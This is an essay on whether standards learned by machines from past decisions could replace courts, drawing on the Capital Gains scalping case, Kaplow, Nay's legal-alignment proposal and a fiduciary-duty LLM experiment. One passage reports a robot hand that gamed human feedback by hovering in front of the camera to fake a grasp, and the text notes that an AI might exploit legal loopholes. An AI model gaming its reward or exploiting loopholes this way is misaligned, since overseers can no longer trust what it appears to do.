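# Can Standards Learned by Machines Replace Courts as the Source of Legal Meaning?

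## Rules, standards and how courts give them meaning

Many legal commands use general words, and lawyers call these commands standards. For example, a driver must take reasonable care, a company director must act in good faith, and an investment adviser may not defraud a client. Most of a standard's content stays open until someone applies it to a particular act. The people with authority to do this are mostly judges, who do it through adjudication, which means deciding a particular dispute after hearing the parties. Agencies also publish regulatory guidance, which explains how they interpret the laws they administer.

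In *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, the legal-AI researcher and entrepreneur John Nay proposes that an AI system could learn a standard from how it has been applied in the past and follow it from the start, with no need for a court to settle what it means. The claim that a machine can guide its own conduct by a learned standard is narrower than the claim that such a standard could decide people's disputes in place of a court, though the two are easy to confuse. Assessing either claim requires knowing what courts contribute when they decide cases.

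### Before or after people act

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) compared a law against driving above 55 miles per hour on an expressway with a law against driving there at an excessive speed. Under the first, a judge only has to determine how fast the car was going. Under the second, the judge must also decide what counts as excessive, which may depend on the road and the weather. For Kaplow, a command is a rule to the extent that lawmakers give it content before people act, and a standard to the extent that judges supply the content afterwards.

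*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) stresses that the difference between rules and standards is one of degree, using the example of a law against releasing hazardous substances into the water supply. Lawmakers can list the substances, leave the courts to decide what counts as "hazardous", or give a partial list with criteria for the rest. The wording does not settle whether the law is a rule or a standard. If the statute contains only the word "hazardous", but everyone knows that judges will rely on a recent government study of the dangers, people can look up the answer before they act, and Kaplow treats the law as essentially a rule.

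A rule can also be more detailed than a standard, because how finely a law distinguishes between cases is separate from when it gets its content. A tax code fixes its content in advance and is extremely detailed, while a court applying the negligence standard to an ordinary claim over a modest sum will look at only a handful of factors.

Most laws mix rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, but it usually has an exception for emergencies, and someone has to decide what counts as an emergency. The US statute on investment advisers mixes both within a single section, and the history of that section shows how a standard acquires meaning.

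### What Congress wrote in 1940

An investment adviser in the United States is a fiduciary, a person who must put someone else's interests ahead of their own. This duty derives from section 206 of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which did not contain the word "fiduciary". One paragraph of the section is close to a rule. It requires an adviser to disclose in writing, and obtain the client's consent, before selling the client securities from the adviser's own account. Another paragraph is a very open standard, forbidding any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" upon a client or prospective client. Congress did not define fraud or deceit.

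The legislators had plenty of material from which to be more specific. The U.S. Supreme Court's account in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc* (1963) starts with a study of the industry that Congress had ordered from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the securities markets. The study focused on conflicts of interest, including ones that advisers might not notice in themselves; a leading adviser told the SEC that he would emphasize "subconscious" motives. Advisers who testified to the SEC condemned colleagues who traded for their own account in securities that interested their clients. The original bill's declaration of policy referred to advisers' "fiduciary obligations". Congress dropped that passage, apparently because advisers feared that a public indictment would ruin a young profession, and kept the general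 prohibition.

### One case, from the facts to the precedent

Capital Gains Research Bureau published a monthly investment newsletter, the *Capital Gains Report*, with about 5,000 subscribers at $18 a year. On six occasions between March and November 1960, the firm bought shares in a company shortly before recommending them to its readers as a long-term investment. Each time, the price and trading volume rose within a few days, and the firm sold at a profit. It did not tell its readers about this practice, which is known in the trade as scalping.

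The SEC sued in the federal district court in New York for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before a full trial, to make the firm disclose such trades in future issues. The hearing established the facts, but whether the firm had broken the law still depended on what "fraud or deceit" meant. The SEC had not shown that anything in the newsletter was false or that the recommendations were bad.

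One side took the words in the narrow, technical sense that judges used in ordinary damages suits, where a plaintiff has to prove an intent to injure and an actual loss. The other side read them broadly enough to cover an adviser who only kept quiet about an important conflict of interest. The district judge took the narrow view and refused the injunction.

The SEC appealed. An appeal is mostly an argument about whether the lower court judge got the law right. A panel of the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld the refusal with one judge dissenting. The full court reheard the case and upheld the refusal again by five votes to four. The dissenters objected that the old doctrines of fraud had developed in a business climate very different from the sale of securities. The Supreme Court, which chooses most of its cases, took this one because of its importance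 to investors and the financial community.

In December 1963 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Arthur Goldberg's opinion began with the purpose of the Act. Congress had wanted to remove conflicts of interest, including unconscious ones, or at least bring them into the open, and requiring proof of bad intent would have defeated that purpose. Goldberg then argued that the lower courts had wrongly treated the meaning of "fraud" as fixed. Judges had long required less proof in equity, the branch of law that developed around flexible remedies such as injunctions, and had expected more candour from fiduciaries than from strangers striking a bargain. Goldberg also cited a close precedent, a 1909 New York case in which a newsletter publisher had taken money to steer readers towards a share and pleaded an honest belief that they would profit. The court called that belief "wholly immaterial".

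Goldberg also had to answer the firm's arguments, an easily overlooked part of adjudication. The firm pointed out that Congress had expressly banned misleading omissions in the Securities Act of 1933 but not in the 1940 Act. Goldberg replied that by 1940 courts had come to treat nondisclosure as a form of fraud, so a separate ban would have been unnecessary. The firm also relied on a 1960 amendment that gave the SEC power to define fraudulent practices by regulation. Goldberg saw no sign that Congress meant such regulations to replace the general prohibition, and he thought the views of Congress in 1960 were poor evidence of what Congress had intended in 1940. Finally, the firm insisted that its advice was honest. Goldberg saw this as another form of the demand for proof of intent, which he had already rejected, because a secret stake in the recommendation was a temptation whether or not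 the adviser gave in to it.

Only Justice Harlan dissented, and Justice Douglas took no part. The Court sent the case back to the district court to proceed on the corrected reading of the law, rather than issuing the injunction itself.

Eighteen judges considered the case, counting the trial judge, the nine members of the full appeals court and the eight justices who took part. They divided eleven to seven on a question of law. Until the Supreme Court ruled, a New York lawyer who had read the existing judgments on section 206 could reasonably have told a client that the section did not cover scalping.

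### How decisions turn a standard into something like a rule

The decision became a precedent, a past decision that later courts must or may follow. Lower federal courts must follow the Supreme Court, but strictly speaking only on what the case decided, and Goldberg kept that narrow. The decision allows courts to require an adviser to disclose the practice of trading on the effect of the adviser's own recommendations. Some witnesses before the SEC had wanted advisers to stop trading in their clients' securities altogether, but the U.S. Supreme Court wrote, "We need not go that far in this case". In a footnote, the Court added that other considerations might matter in a criminal prosecution or in a proceeding to revoke an adviser's registration. Limits like these make it easier for a later court to distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in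 a way that matters. The Supreme Court can also overrule its own decision, which ends that decision's force as law.

Later judges took more from the opinion than its narrow result. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) traces these later readings in its footnotes. In 1977 the Supreme Court explained the 1963 decision as resting on Congress's intention to establish "federal fiduciary standards" for advisers, and in 1979 it stated that section 206 establishes them. Successive readings of one opinion thus turned a duty that Congress had not spelled out into settled law. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., relied on the 1963 case when it wrote that simple negligence can be enough to violate the "fraud or deceit" paragraph. A neighbouring paragraph, which bans schemes "to defraud", still requires proof of a guilty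 state of mind.

Kaplow describes precedent as converting a standard, perhaps only partially, into a rule. The law on advisers who quietly buy a share and then recommend it fits this description. An adviser who asked in 1941 whether this was lawful could get only a forecast, but from 1964 the question had an answer.

"Partial" is also accurate, because the duty is to disclose "material" facts, and someone must still decide which facts are material. The injunction the SEC requested was meant to make the standard specific, but it covered purchases "within a very short period" before a recommendation, which is itself a standard because it gives no number of days.

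Kaplow is sceptical of making law this way. If a court will eventually announce something like a rule, announcing it at the outset would spare everyone years of uncertainty. Defenders of waiting usually say that it brings in information, but one lawsuit is a single data point, and a commissioned study would often provide more. The advisers' case supports Kaplow's criticism. The decision came twenty-three years after the Act, although much of what persuaded the Court (the SEC's study, the congressional hearings and the 1909 judgment) was available when Congress voted. The lawsuit added a concrete practice and opponents with a reason to test each other's reading of the Act.

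But some of this openness may be deliberate, and the case for it is particularly strong for fraud. The 1963 opinion quotes a 1759 letter in which the English judge Lord Hardwicke warned that if courts ever defined fraud completely, people would evade the definition with "new schemes". Kaplow concedes that where the aim is to restrain fraud, more detail in advance may simply help people get round the law. On this view, a court that removed all of the openness would be doing its job badly.

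### What the agency added

Courts had already established that advisers owe a fiduciary duty, but no single official document set out what it required day to day until the SEC published its interpretation in 2019. The interpretation divides the duty into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Under the duty of loyalty, an adviser must eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The duty of care includes giving advice in the client's best interest, so an adviser to an ordinary retail client should at least ask about the client's finances, experience, financial sophistication and goals. In an ongoing relationship, the adviser may have to ask again after learning that the client has retired or that the client's marriage has ended. Adviser and client may agree on a limited service, but they cannot waive the duty as a whole by contract.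 The same rules apply to automated "robo-advisers".

The SEC had published a draft in 2018 and received more than 150 letters about it. Some led to changes in the text. The draft said that an adviser "must" update a client's profile, while the final version says that updating "will generally be necessary". Other correspondents asked the SEC to turn the whole document into formal regulations. It refused because it wanted advisers to have the flexibility to meet a broad standard in the context of their own services. The SEC therefore reduced the uncertainty but chose not to replace the standard with rules.

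In this process, as in litigation, interested parties argue and an official body responds, but the timing is different. A court rules only after someone has acted and someone else has complained, and its judgment can attach consequences to past conduct. The injunction of 1963 was mild in this respect, since it concerned only future newsletters. An agency can address a whole industry at once, before any particular adviser has done anything wrong, and it can take up questions that no one has litigated.

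Guidance also carries less authority. A final judgment binds the parties, and a higher court's reading of a statute binds the courts below it, but an agency's interpretation binds no court. For decades the difference was smaller in practice, because *Chevron* deference required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The lawyers Renshaw, Hacker and Keating (2026) describe an early consequence for advisers in *How 2nd Circ. Gave Loper Bright Real Force In SEC Cases*.

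In *United States Securities & Exchange Commission v. Evarist C. Amah* (2026), the Second Circuit threw out a finding against Amah under the Advisers Act and told the trial court to work out the statute's meaning for itself. Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup* (2026) reports that Amah had solicited investments from members of his religious community with false and misleading statements. The Advisers Act covers only people who give advice "for compensation", and the trial judge had relied on the SEC's interpretation in holding that Amah was covered. The appeals court upheld his liability under two other securities statutes, along with two of the three civil penalties of $223,229 that Bloomberg Law's *SEC Must Bolster Arguments for ‘Adviser’ Liability in Fraud Case* (2026) lists. Court rulings also vary in authority, and this one was a summary order, a short decision that does not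 bind later panels as precedent.

Guidance can also come to have less effect in practice without being withdrawn. In March 2026 the SEC settled a case against a robo-adviser, Ally Invest Advisors, over undisclosed conflicts of interest. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* points out that this action rests on the duty of disclosure from the 1963 judgment rather than the wider duty in the 2019 interpretation, as do all but one of the fiduciary cases under the agency's current chairman. The 2019 interpretation is still in force, but the agency's cases are a better guide to what it will pursue.

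In December 2026 the SEC added to its guidance with the *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, which concerns votes at shareholder meetings. It says that an adviser and a client whose fund merely tracks an index may agree that the adviser will not vote the client's shares at all, provided that the adviser fully discloses the arrangement and the client gives informed consent. This is about as close to a rule as guidance gets, and it required no lawsuit. However, the supplement covers only proxy voting and is not a general interpretation of the fiduciary duty. It also repeats that statements by the agency's staff, as opposed to its commissioners, have no legal force.

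### Learning from examples

Programmers can write a rule into software as an if-then statement, such as one requiring an adviser who buys a share within five days before recommending it to disclose the purchase. Such a program needs no data, but it misses an adviser who buys six days before. Machine learning starts from examples. A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. In the simplest form of training, developers supply descriptions of past situations together with the right answers, such as summaries of what various advisers did and whether a court found a violation. The model produces an answer for each, and a training procedure measures the error and repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. Nobody writes down the resulting test, which exists only in those numbers. Developers then try the model on examples that they held back. If it does well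 on those, it has generalised, meaning that it has picked up patterns that apply to new cases rather than just memorising the old ones. Nay compares hand-written if-then code to a legal rule and generalising from data to a legal standard. As Nay also acknowledges, training never covers every situation that a system will meet in use, so a model faced with one of Lord Hardwicke's new schemes has to extrapolate from the old ones.

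## The proposal to learn standards from past decisions

Nay starts from this gap between training and use. To train a system that acts, developers often write a reward function, which scores the system's actions, and then adjust the system to raise its scores. An ideal reward function would give the right value to every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, so the scores only approximate what people want.

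Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, describes how training a machine on human scores can go wrong. Researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, using scores from a person watching through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward. Writing rules by hand has problems too. In an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, which Nay cites, 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. The programs issued markedly different numbers and types of citations when run on the same driving data. Although speed limits are among the clearest legal rules, the programmers still had to make choices that the rules did not settle.

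### Filling the gaps with standards

Nay compares giving an AI system a goal to signing a contract, an analogy that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had drawn earlier. No contract lists everything that might happen between the parties. Contracts work anyway, partly because people fill the gaps with familiar standards, such as what is "reasonable" or "material". Nay wants AI systems to fill the gaps in their instructions the same way. A driver who strictly obeys a limit of 60 miles per hour may get a dying passenger to hospital too late, but a driver told to drive reasonably could go faster in an emergency.

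The main example is fiduciary duty, on which Nay has also run a small experiment. The parties to an ordinary contract are assumed to look after themselves, but a fiduciary usually knows more than the client or has more control. Nay expects people who rely on capable AI systems to be in the client's position. By law, any gain that a fiduciary makes through the relationship belongs to the client unless the two agree otherwise, so a fiduciary who wants to keep a profit has a reason to disclose it and ask. Nay suggests that an AI system could learn from this rule to disclose a possible gain and seek consent before taking it.

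The central claim is that standards used this way need no adjudication, because they can be "learned from past legal application and implemented up front". Developers would train a model on judgments and regulatory guidance, and the system would apply the learned standard when choosing what to do. The system would have an answer before it acted, unlike an adviser in 1941, but that answer might be wrong.

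Nay qualifies this claim by contrasting the AI's use of standards with "their legal creation and evolution", which still depend on courts. Nay's earlier paper, *Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Law as Data*, says one advantage of legal standards is that disputes about them have a verifiable answer, ultimately from a court opinion and, short of that, from legal experts. Courts therefore supply both the examples that the model learns from and the final check on whether it learned them correctly. On this reading, Nay is making the narrow claim that an AI can guide its own conduct by a learned standard.

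### What Nay leaves to people

Nay sets a limit on the proposal: "Humans should always be the engine of law-making." Nay argues that only democratic institutions should set new precedent, so that the law continues to express human views. Nay uses "precedent" more broadly than lawyers usually do, to include passing statutes, issuing agency rules, publishing judicial opinions and systematically enforcing the law.

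The 2025 restatement, written after Nay had founded the company Norm Ai, keeps this limit. But while the 2023 article was about AI in general, the restatement proposes putting the learned standards into specialised legal and regulatory systems, which act as guardrails for other AI agents. This makes the limit harder to apply. A firm that checks its own agents against a learned standard is only trying to comply with the law. If a regulator required every firm to use the same checking system, and the system blocked thousands of actions a day, that would look a lot like systematic enforcement, which Nay reserves for people.

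### Why law and not the developers' ethics

Developers could instead write down their own ethical principles and train a system on those. Nay gives six reasons against making this the main approach. No ethical theory is precise enough to build from, and nobody has tested one outside universities the way courts test law. Philosophers have no settled precedents. Even if developers agreed on a theory, they would have no way to get everyone else to accept it and no recognised procedure for revising it as moral views change. Finally, because companies want to avoid liability, they have a motive to buy a law-abiding system but may have none to buy one that is only ethical.

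Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Lawyers disagree too, as the eleven-to-seven split among the judges in the 1963 advisers' case shows. But the Supreme Court could end that disagreement with a decision that lower courts had to follow, and Congress could have changed the result by statute, while ethics has no equivalent institutions. So the best argument for using law depends on institutions that keep deciding and revising it, and a learned standard gets its authority from them.

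Nay concedes that law reflects the distribution of political power as well as citizens' values, that it does not cover many things people care about, and that an AI could find loopholes and exploit them aggressively. Nay therefore keeps a secondary role for ethics. A separate objection, about legitimacy, is that people may have no reason to accept a machine's application of even a perfectly democratic law.

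### Legal alignment in 2026

The idea is now part of a wider field called legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by seventeen researchers in law, computer science and related subjects, defines this as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. The survey cites Nay among the earlier proposals. It starts from a complaint similar to Nay's, that companies largely decide for themselves how their systems should behave, through documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's model spec, with little public input.

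The survey divides the field into three lines of research. The first uses the content of the law as a target, so that a system selling a product would refrain from fraud, as a human seller must. The second applies methods of legal interpretation to cases that a system's instructions do not clearly cover. The third uses legal concepts as a model for designing trustworthy relationships between people and AI systems. A learned standard draws mostly on the first two, since the system needs both the content of "fraud or deceit" and a way to extend it to new conduct.

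Kolt and colleagues are more modest than Nay about what law can do. Nay wants law to be the core framework for alignment, with ethics as a supplement. In their survey, Kolt and colleagues treat legal compliance as a "lower bound" that other methods should build on, and insist that it does not replace regulation of the companies themselves. They also set out choices that someone must make before a system can follow the law, such as which country's law applies, which areas of law to include and how to interpret them. The method of interpretation can decide a case, as the choice between two readings of "fraud" did in 1963, so a developer who picks the method brings some of their own judgment back in.

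There is little official support for holding AI systems to human law. Recent statutes in California and New York fit the idea, since they refer to AI conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. But Kolt and colleagues worry that the idea lacks wider institutional backing and concrete governance initiatives.

### Micro-directives

Other scholars have proposed giving machines a larger role in the law. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) predicted a new form of law they called the micro-directive. A legislature would enact a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, one for each situation. When someone faced a legal choice, a machine would select the command that applied and send it to them.

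Casey and Niblett's best-known illustration, quoted in Eliot's *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives* (2020), is a dashboard that gives a driver with twelve years' experience a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. Their later essay, *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, uses more familiar examples. A yield sign is a standard, a stop sign is a clumsy rule, and a smart traffic light, which takes in data about the junction and shows the driver only red or green, is an early micro-directive.

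Micro-directives go further than Nay's proposal. Nay's system learns what courts have required of people and applies it to its own conduct, whereas a micro-directive tells people what they must do, and the law adapts to new situations "without further legislative or judicial action". A machine created the 51.2 limit, and a driver who keeps to it has complied, so no judge needs to decide whether the speed was reasonable. People still choose the broad goal, but the machine supplies the detailed content that judges supply under a standard. Nay would reserve writing that content for human institutions. Micro-directives therefore come close to the broad claim that machines could take over from courts.

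They also require lawmakers to state their objective precisely and in advance, as Casey and Niblett point out, and legislatures often avoid doing this. An algorithm designed only to minimise car accidents would set every speed limit at zero, so someone must put numerical weights on safety, travel time, fuel and pollution. This is feasible where people agree on a measurable aim. Decisions about bail, for example, mostly balance the risk that a defendant will flee or reoffend against the cost of detention. Criminal sentencing is harder, because retribution and deterrence call for different sentences and lawmakers have not chosen between them.

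Casey and Niblett describe a shortcut that is close to Nay's position. Where lawmakers cannot agree on an objective but are broadly satisfied with judges' decisions, a machine could predict how past judges would have decided each case and turn the prediction into a command. They suggest using this approach to distinguish employees from independent contractors, because observing how judges draw that line is easier than specifying how much weight to give tax revenue, employment and fairness.

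Even this raises a difficulty when the model predicts that judges would disagree. Suppose it predicts that 60 per cent of judges would hold a defendant liable. If the law then treats every such defendant as liable, a 60 per cent risk becomes a certainty. Awarding 60 per cent of the damages in every case instead would be, as Casey and Niblett say, a dramatic change in legal doctrine. Nay's version mostly avoids this difficulty, because a system that guides only its own conduct can leave a doubtful act undone or ask a person first.

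Precise commands announced in advance also help people who want to evade them, as Lord Hardwicke warned about definitions of fraud. Casey and Niblett partly address this by proposing to fix the algorithm in advance but reveal its command only after the person has acted. The government could not change its mind afterwards, and a taxpayer could not search the command for loopholes. But an honest taxpayer would be as uncertain as under an ordinary standard, so Casey and Niblett would confine the method to areas where evasion is a bigger worry than uncertainty.

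Governments have so far attempted much less. In 2020 officials in New South Wales translated a regulation on community gaming into code, and the state's consumer regulator used it to build a compliance tool. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that most such work is still at the pilot stage and concentrates on prescriptive rules, such as those that determine who qualifies for a benefit or how much tax is due. These projects put existing rules into a form that software can run, so they don't have to turn a broad goal into a specific command, which is the hard part of a micro-directive.

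### What a learned standard costs

In the 2023 article, Nay also makes an argument about cost, which the restatement leaves out. It builds on Kaplow's observation that standards usually cost less to create than rules but more to use, because each person deciding how to act, and each court afterwards, must work out what the standard requires. Nay argues that machine learning changes this pattern because training a model on a standard and checking the result are expensive, but applying the learned standard to another case is cheap.

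A simple formula captures the trade-off. If setting up a standard has a fixed cost F and each application costs c, then n applications cost F + nc in total. Take some invented figures. A legislature spends $100,000 enacting a vague standard, and each application by a court costs $5,000. A developer spends $10 million training and checking a learned version, which then costs $1 per application. The totals are equal when

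100,000 + 5,000n = 10,000,000 + n

which gives n = 9,900,000 / 4,999, or about 1,980. Below that number the court is cheaper. At 10,000 applications the court-applied standard has cost $50.1 million and the learned one just over $10 million.

This assumes that the law does not change. Suppose instead that a new judgment or statute sometimes makes the model out of date, and that retraining and rechecking it costs $2 million each time. The court has no separate updating cost here, because judges revise a standard as they decide cases. Each update then adds about 400 applications to the break-even point.

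| Updates | Fixed cost of the learned standard, with updates | Break-even point (applications) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 1,980 |
| 1 | $12 million | 2,380 |
| 5 | $20 million | 3,981 |
| 10 | $30 million | 5,981 |

The rate of use matters as much as the total. With one update a year, the learned standard needs just over 400 applications annually to cover the cost of its updates. At 300 a year it never breaks even. At 1,000 a year it breaks even after about 3.3 years, compared with two years if the law never changed. The cost argument is therefore stronger for standards that people apply constantly and courts seldom revise than for those in specialised or fast-changing areas of law.

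Errors can change the result more than updates do. If the learned standard gets one more case in fifty wrong than a court would, and each mistake costs $50,000, the average cost per application rises by $1,000 and the break-even point moves to about 2,476. One extra mistake in ten cases adds $5,000 per application, which eliminates the saving.

The comparison itself is also flawed, because a court's $5,000 buys a hearing and a decision that binds the parties, while the model's $1 buys an answer for the system's own use. Most of the choices an AI assistant makes in a day would never have led to a lawsuit, so a lawyer's advice is a fairer alternative for the narrow claim. If that advice costs $500 each time and the other figures stay the same, the break-even point rises to about 19,840 applications, which widely used software could still reach quickly. The court is the right comparison for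 the broad claim, but the learned standard would then have to provide what a court provides, including a hearing, which $1 would not cover.

The $10 million also leaves out the cost of the past decisions in the training data. Litigants and taxpayers paid for those decisions and would have to pay for any new ones used in updates.

### What has to be true

The proposal rests on five premises:

1. Past decisions contain the standard.
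2. A model can recover it from them.
3. New cases resemble old ones closely enough.
4. Applying a standard is different from making law.
5. Courts keep supplying decisions.

Whether past decisions contain the standard depends partly on when the model is trained. A model trained on judgments about section 206 just before the Supreme Court ruled in 1963 would have learned the narrow reading of fraud that the Court was about to reject. A model that also had the 1909 newsletter judgment and the SEC's study might have done better, but somebody would have had to see that these mattered. Past decisions can also contain quirks and biases that nobody wants in the standard. Casey and Niblett expect a model of judicial behaviour to smooth out individual judges' quirks but reproduce any bias that most judges share.

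Even a perfect set of decisions may not determine what a model learns from it, because different tests can fit the same examples. On all six occasions in the 1963 case, the publisher hid its stake in a share and then sold at a profit. A model could fit those facts by treating either the undisclosed stake or the secret profit as the violation. The two tests give different results only when an adviser secretly buys a share, recommends it and loses money. On Justice Goldberg's reasoning the loss should make no difference, but that reasoning would be missing from the training data of a model trained only on facts and outcomes.

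The proposal requires new cases to resemble old ones, which rules out some areas of law. Casey and Niblett regard rarely litigated areas as unsuitable for predicting judges, because too few decisions exist to cover what might happen. Fraud is also a poor fit because, as Lord Hardwicke expected, people devise "new schemes" that may not resemble past ones.

Nay's limit depends on the distinction between applying a standard and making law, which is blurred for standards. On Kaplow's definition, judges give a standard its content when they apply it, so a system that applies one to a truly new situation has to supply some of the content itself. For the narrow claim, Nay can reasonably reply that the system's choice binds nobody and that a court that later hears a complaint can ignore it. That reply fails for the broad claim, because if the system's answer settles a dispute between two people,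 it determines their rights in a case that no court has decided, which is part of what Nay wanted to keep for human institutions.

The proposal needs a continuing supply of decisions, which its own success could eventually reduce. Casey and Niblett warn that if algorithmic decisions replace judicial ones, there will be few or no new cases, and the law will stop evolving. Nay's version doesn't replace judges, but it relies on the law being continually revised to keep AI systems aligned with what citizens want. Courts do much of that revision for standards, and they can do it only if people keep bringing them disputes.

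## How a model is trained on a standard

Courts set out legal standards in opinions, which mix the facts of a dispute with procedure, argument, quotations from older cases and remarks that are not needed for the decision. Before a model can learn "fraud or deceit" or "reasonable care" from this material, a developer has to turn it into examples that pair a situation with the right answer. This step, which comes before training, involves many of the choices that shape the learned standard.

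### From opinions to examples

The developer first collects opinions, choosing which courts and years to include and which cases count as being about the standard. A search for "breach of fiduciary duty" also finds opinions that mention the duty only in passing, so someone has to filter the results and should also check what happened to each case later. The lower courts' opinions in the 1963 advisers' case are still in the law reports, and unless they are marked as reversed, a model would learn from them as readily as from Justice Goldberg's Supreme Court opinion.

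The next step is to extract the facts and the outcome from each opinion. People used to do this by hand, but a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, can now do it quickly. The description of the facts must not give away the outcome. For example, it can say that "the director received a warning on Monday and did not reply", but not that "the director carelessly ignored a warning", because "carelessly" reveals the verdict. This is hard because the judge usually knows who is going to win by the time he or she writes up the facts.

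The developer can then train a model or prompt one. Developers who train a model often fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on legal examples. Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The developer describes a situation and asks how a court would see it, so the answer depends on what the model learned in its general training, from textbooks and news reports as well as judgments.

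Finally, the developer tests the model on cases it has not seen. A fair test uses only information that existed before each decision. Eliot (2020), in *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning*, quotes a study by Katz and colleagues that tested a model this way on US Supreme Court decisions from 1816 to 2015. The model predicted 70.2 per cent of case outcomes correctly, but over the last hundred years it beat a simple baseline by only about 5 per cent. An accuracy score means little without such a baseline. Some researchers have reported accuracy above 90 per cent on other courts, but McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, notes that properly designed tests usually give more modest results.

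### The fiduciary experiment

In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) tried most of these steps on fiduciary duty. The legal data company Fastcase supplied more than 18,000 federal district court and state court opinions, written between 2018 and 2022, that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty. Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed the duty most extensively.

A language model from OpenAI, text-davinci-003, then divided each opinion into chronological steps. Each step had three parts: the situation, what the alleged fiduciary did, and whether the court's view of that action was positive, negative or uncertain. Nay called the third part the "legal reward" because developers could later use it as the score when training a system to act. The model was prompted to leave out text unrelated to the facts, such as discussion of other cases. It also reviewed its own output, and opinions for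 which its confidence was low were dropped. Just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each.

One of them concerned a retirement plan that M&T Bank ran for its employees. In one step, which was labeled negative, the bank bought Wilmington Trust and added six of that company's expensive and poorly performing funds to the plan.

For the test, three OpenAI models received the situation and the action and had to predict the label. None had been trained on the examples. Only steps with a positive or negative label counted, and the two were about equally common, so always giving the same answer would have scored roughly 50 per cent.

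| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when the model put its confidence above 50 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% | gave no confidence scores |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 78% | 81% |

Nay took the improvement as a sign that models would get better at legal standards as their general abilities grew. All three models are long obsolete, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but anyone who repeated the test with a current model would run into the same problems with its design.

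The model with the highest score had also generated the labels. If it misread an opinion when labelling a step, it could easily make the same mistake when predicting the label, and the test would count the mistake as correct. Paralegals were still checking the labels when Nay released the results.

Some descriptions also revealed the answer. One step in the M&T case describes the action as "M&T Bank failed to monitor the Plan's investments", and a reader who knew nothing about fiduciary law would guess that the court disapproved. Several situations begin with "Plaintiffs allege". Early in an American lawsuit, a judge often decides only whether the allegations would amount to a breach if they were true. A negative label taken from such a ruling may therefore record an accusation that the judge allowed to go forward, and the bank might still have won.

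The experiment also did not train models on the labels, which Nay proposed as a later step. It showed that general-purpose models had already learned something about fiduciary duty from ordinary text. Nay described the work as an early proof of concept.

### Disputes that end without a judgment

Even perfect labels would cover only disputes that reached a judge, and most settle first. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) argued that the disputes that go to trial are not representative of the rest.

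Their model places every dispute on a line. In a negligence case, the position might show how little care the defendant took. The legal standard is a fixed point on the line, and the plaintiff wins every case beyond it. Both sides know where the standard is, but each can only estimate where their own case falls. They go to trial when

P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub> > (C − S) / J

P<sub>p</sub> is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, and P<sub>d</sub> is the defendant's estimate of the same chance. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the sum at stake. A trial happens when the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by enough to outweigh the savings from settling.

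Suppose $100,000 is at stake and settling would save each side $10,000. A trial then requires the parties' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning to differ by more than 20 percentage points. They are most likely to differ this much when the case is close. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) shows that the same disagreement about the facts can produce a gap of 34 points in a close case and only about 2 in a clear one.

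- In a close case, the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 50 per cent and the defendant puts it at 16 per cent. The plaintiff will not accept less than $40,000 and the defendant will not pay more than $26,000, so they go to trial.
- In a case that the plaintiff is almost sure to win, the estimates are 99.9 and 97.8 per cent. The plaintiff will accept anything above $89,900 and the defendant will pay up to $107,800, so they settle.

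This can change a collection of judgments a great deal. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, 900 are clear and 100 are close. If 1 per cent of the clear disputes and 30 per cent of the close ones end in a judgment, the developer gets 39 judgments. The close disputes are a tenth of the total but account for 30 of those judgments, or about three-quarters of the data.

Judgments mostly concern close cases, which help show where the boundary of a standard lies but give a poor idea of how often people break it. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time, both about violations and about lawful conduct. On a set of judgments in which half the defendants broke the law, 90 per cent of its warnings will be correct. But suppose an AI assistant uses the model to check 1,000 of its own planned actions, of which only 10 would be violations. The model catches 9 of them and also flags 99 lawful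 actions, so only about one warning in twelve is correct. A real model should do better on actions far from the boundary, but judgments contain few such actions to learn from.

Unequal stakes distort the data in another way. A company that faces many similar claims may have more to lose from a judgment than any one plaintiff has to gain, because other plaintiffs will use the judgment against it. In Priest and Klein's model, plaintiffs then win fewer than half of the cases tried. The company settles the cases it might lose and fights the others, so a model trained on the results would be trained on decisions that approve the company's conduct more often than they should.

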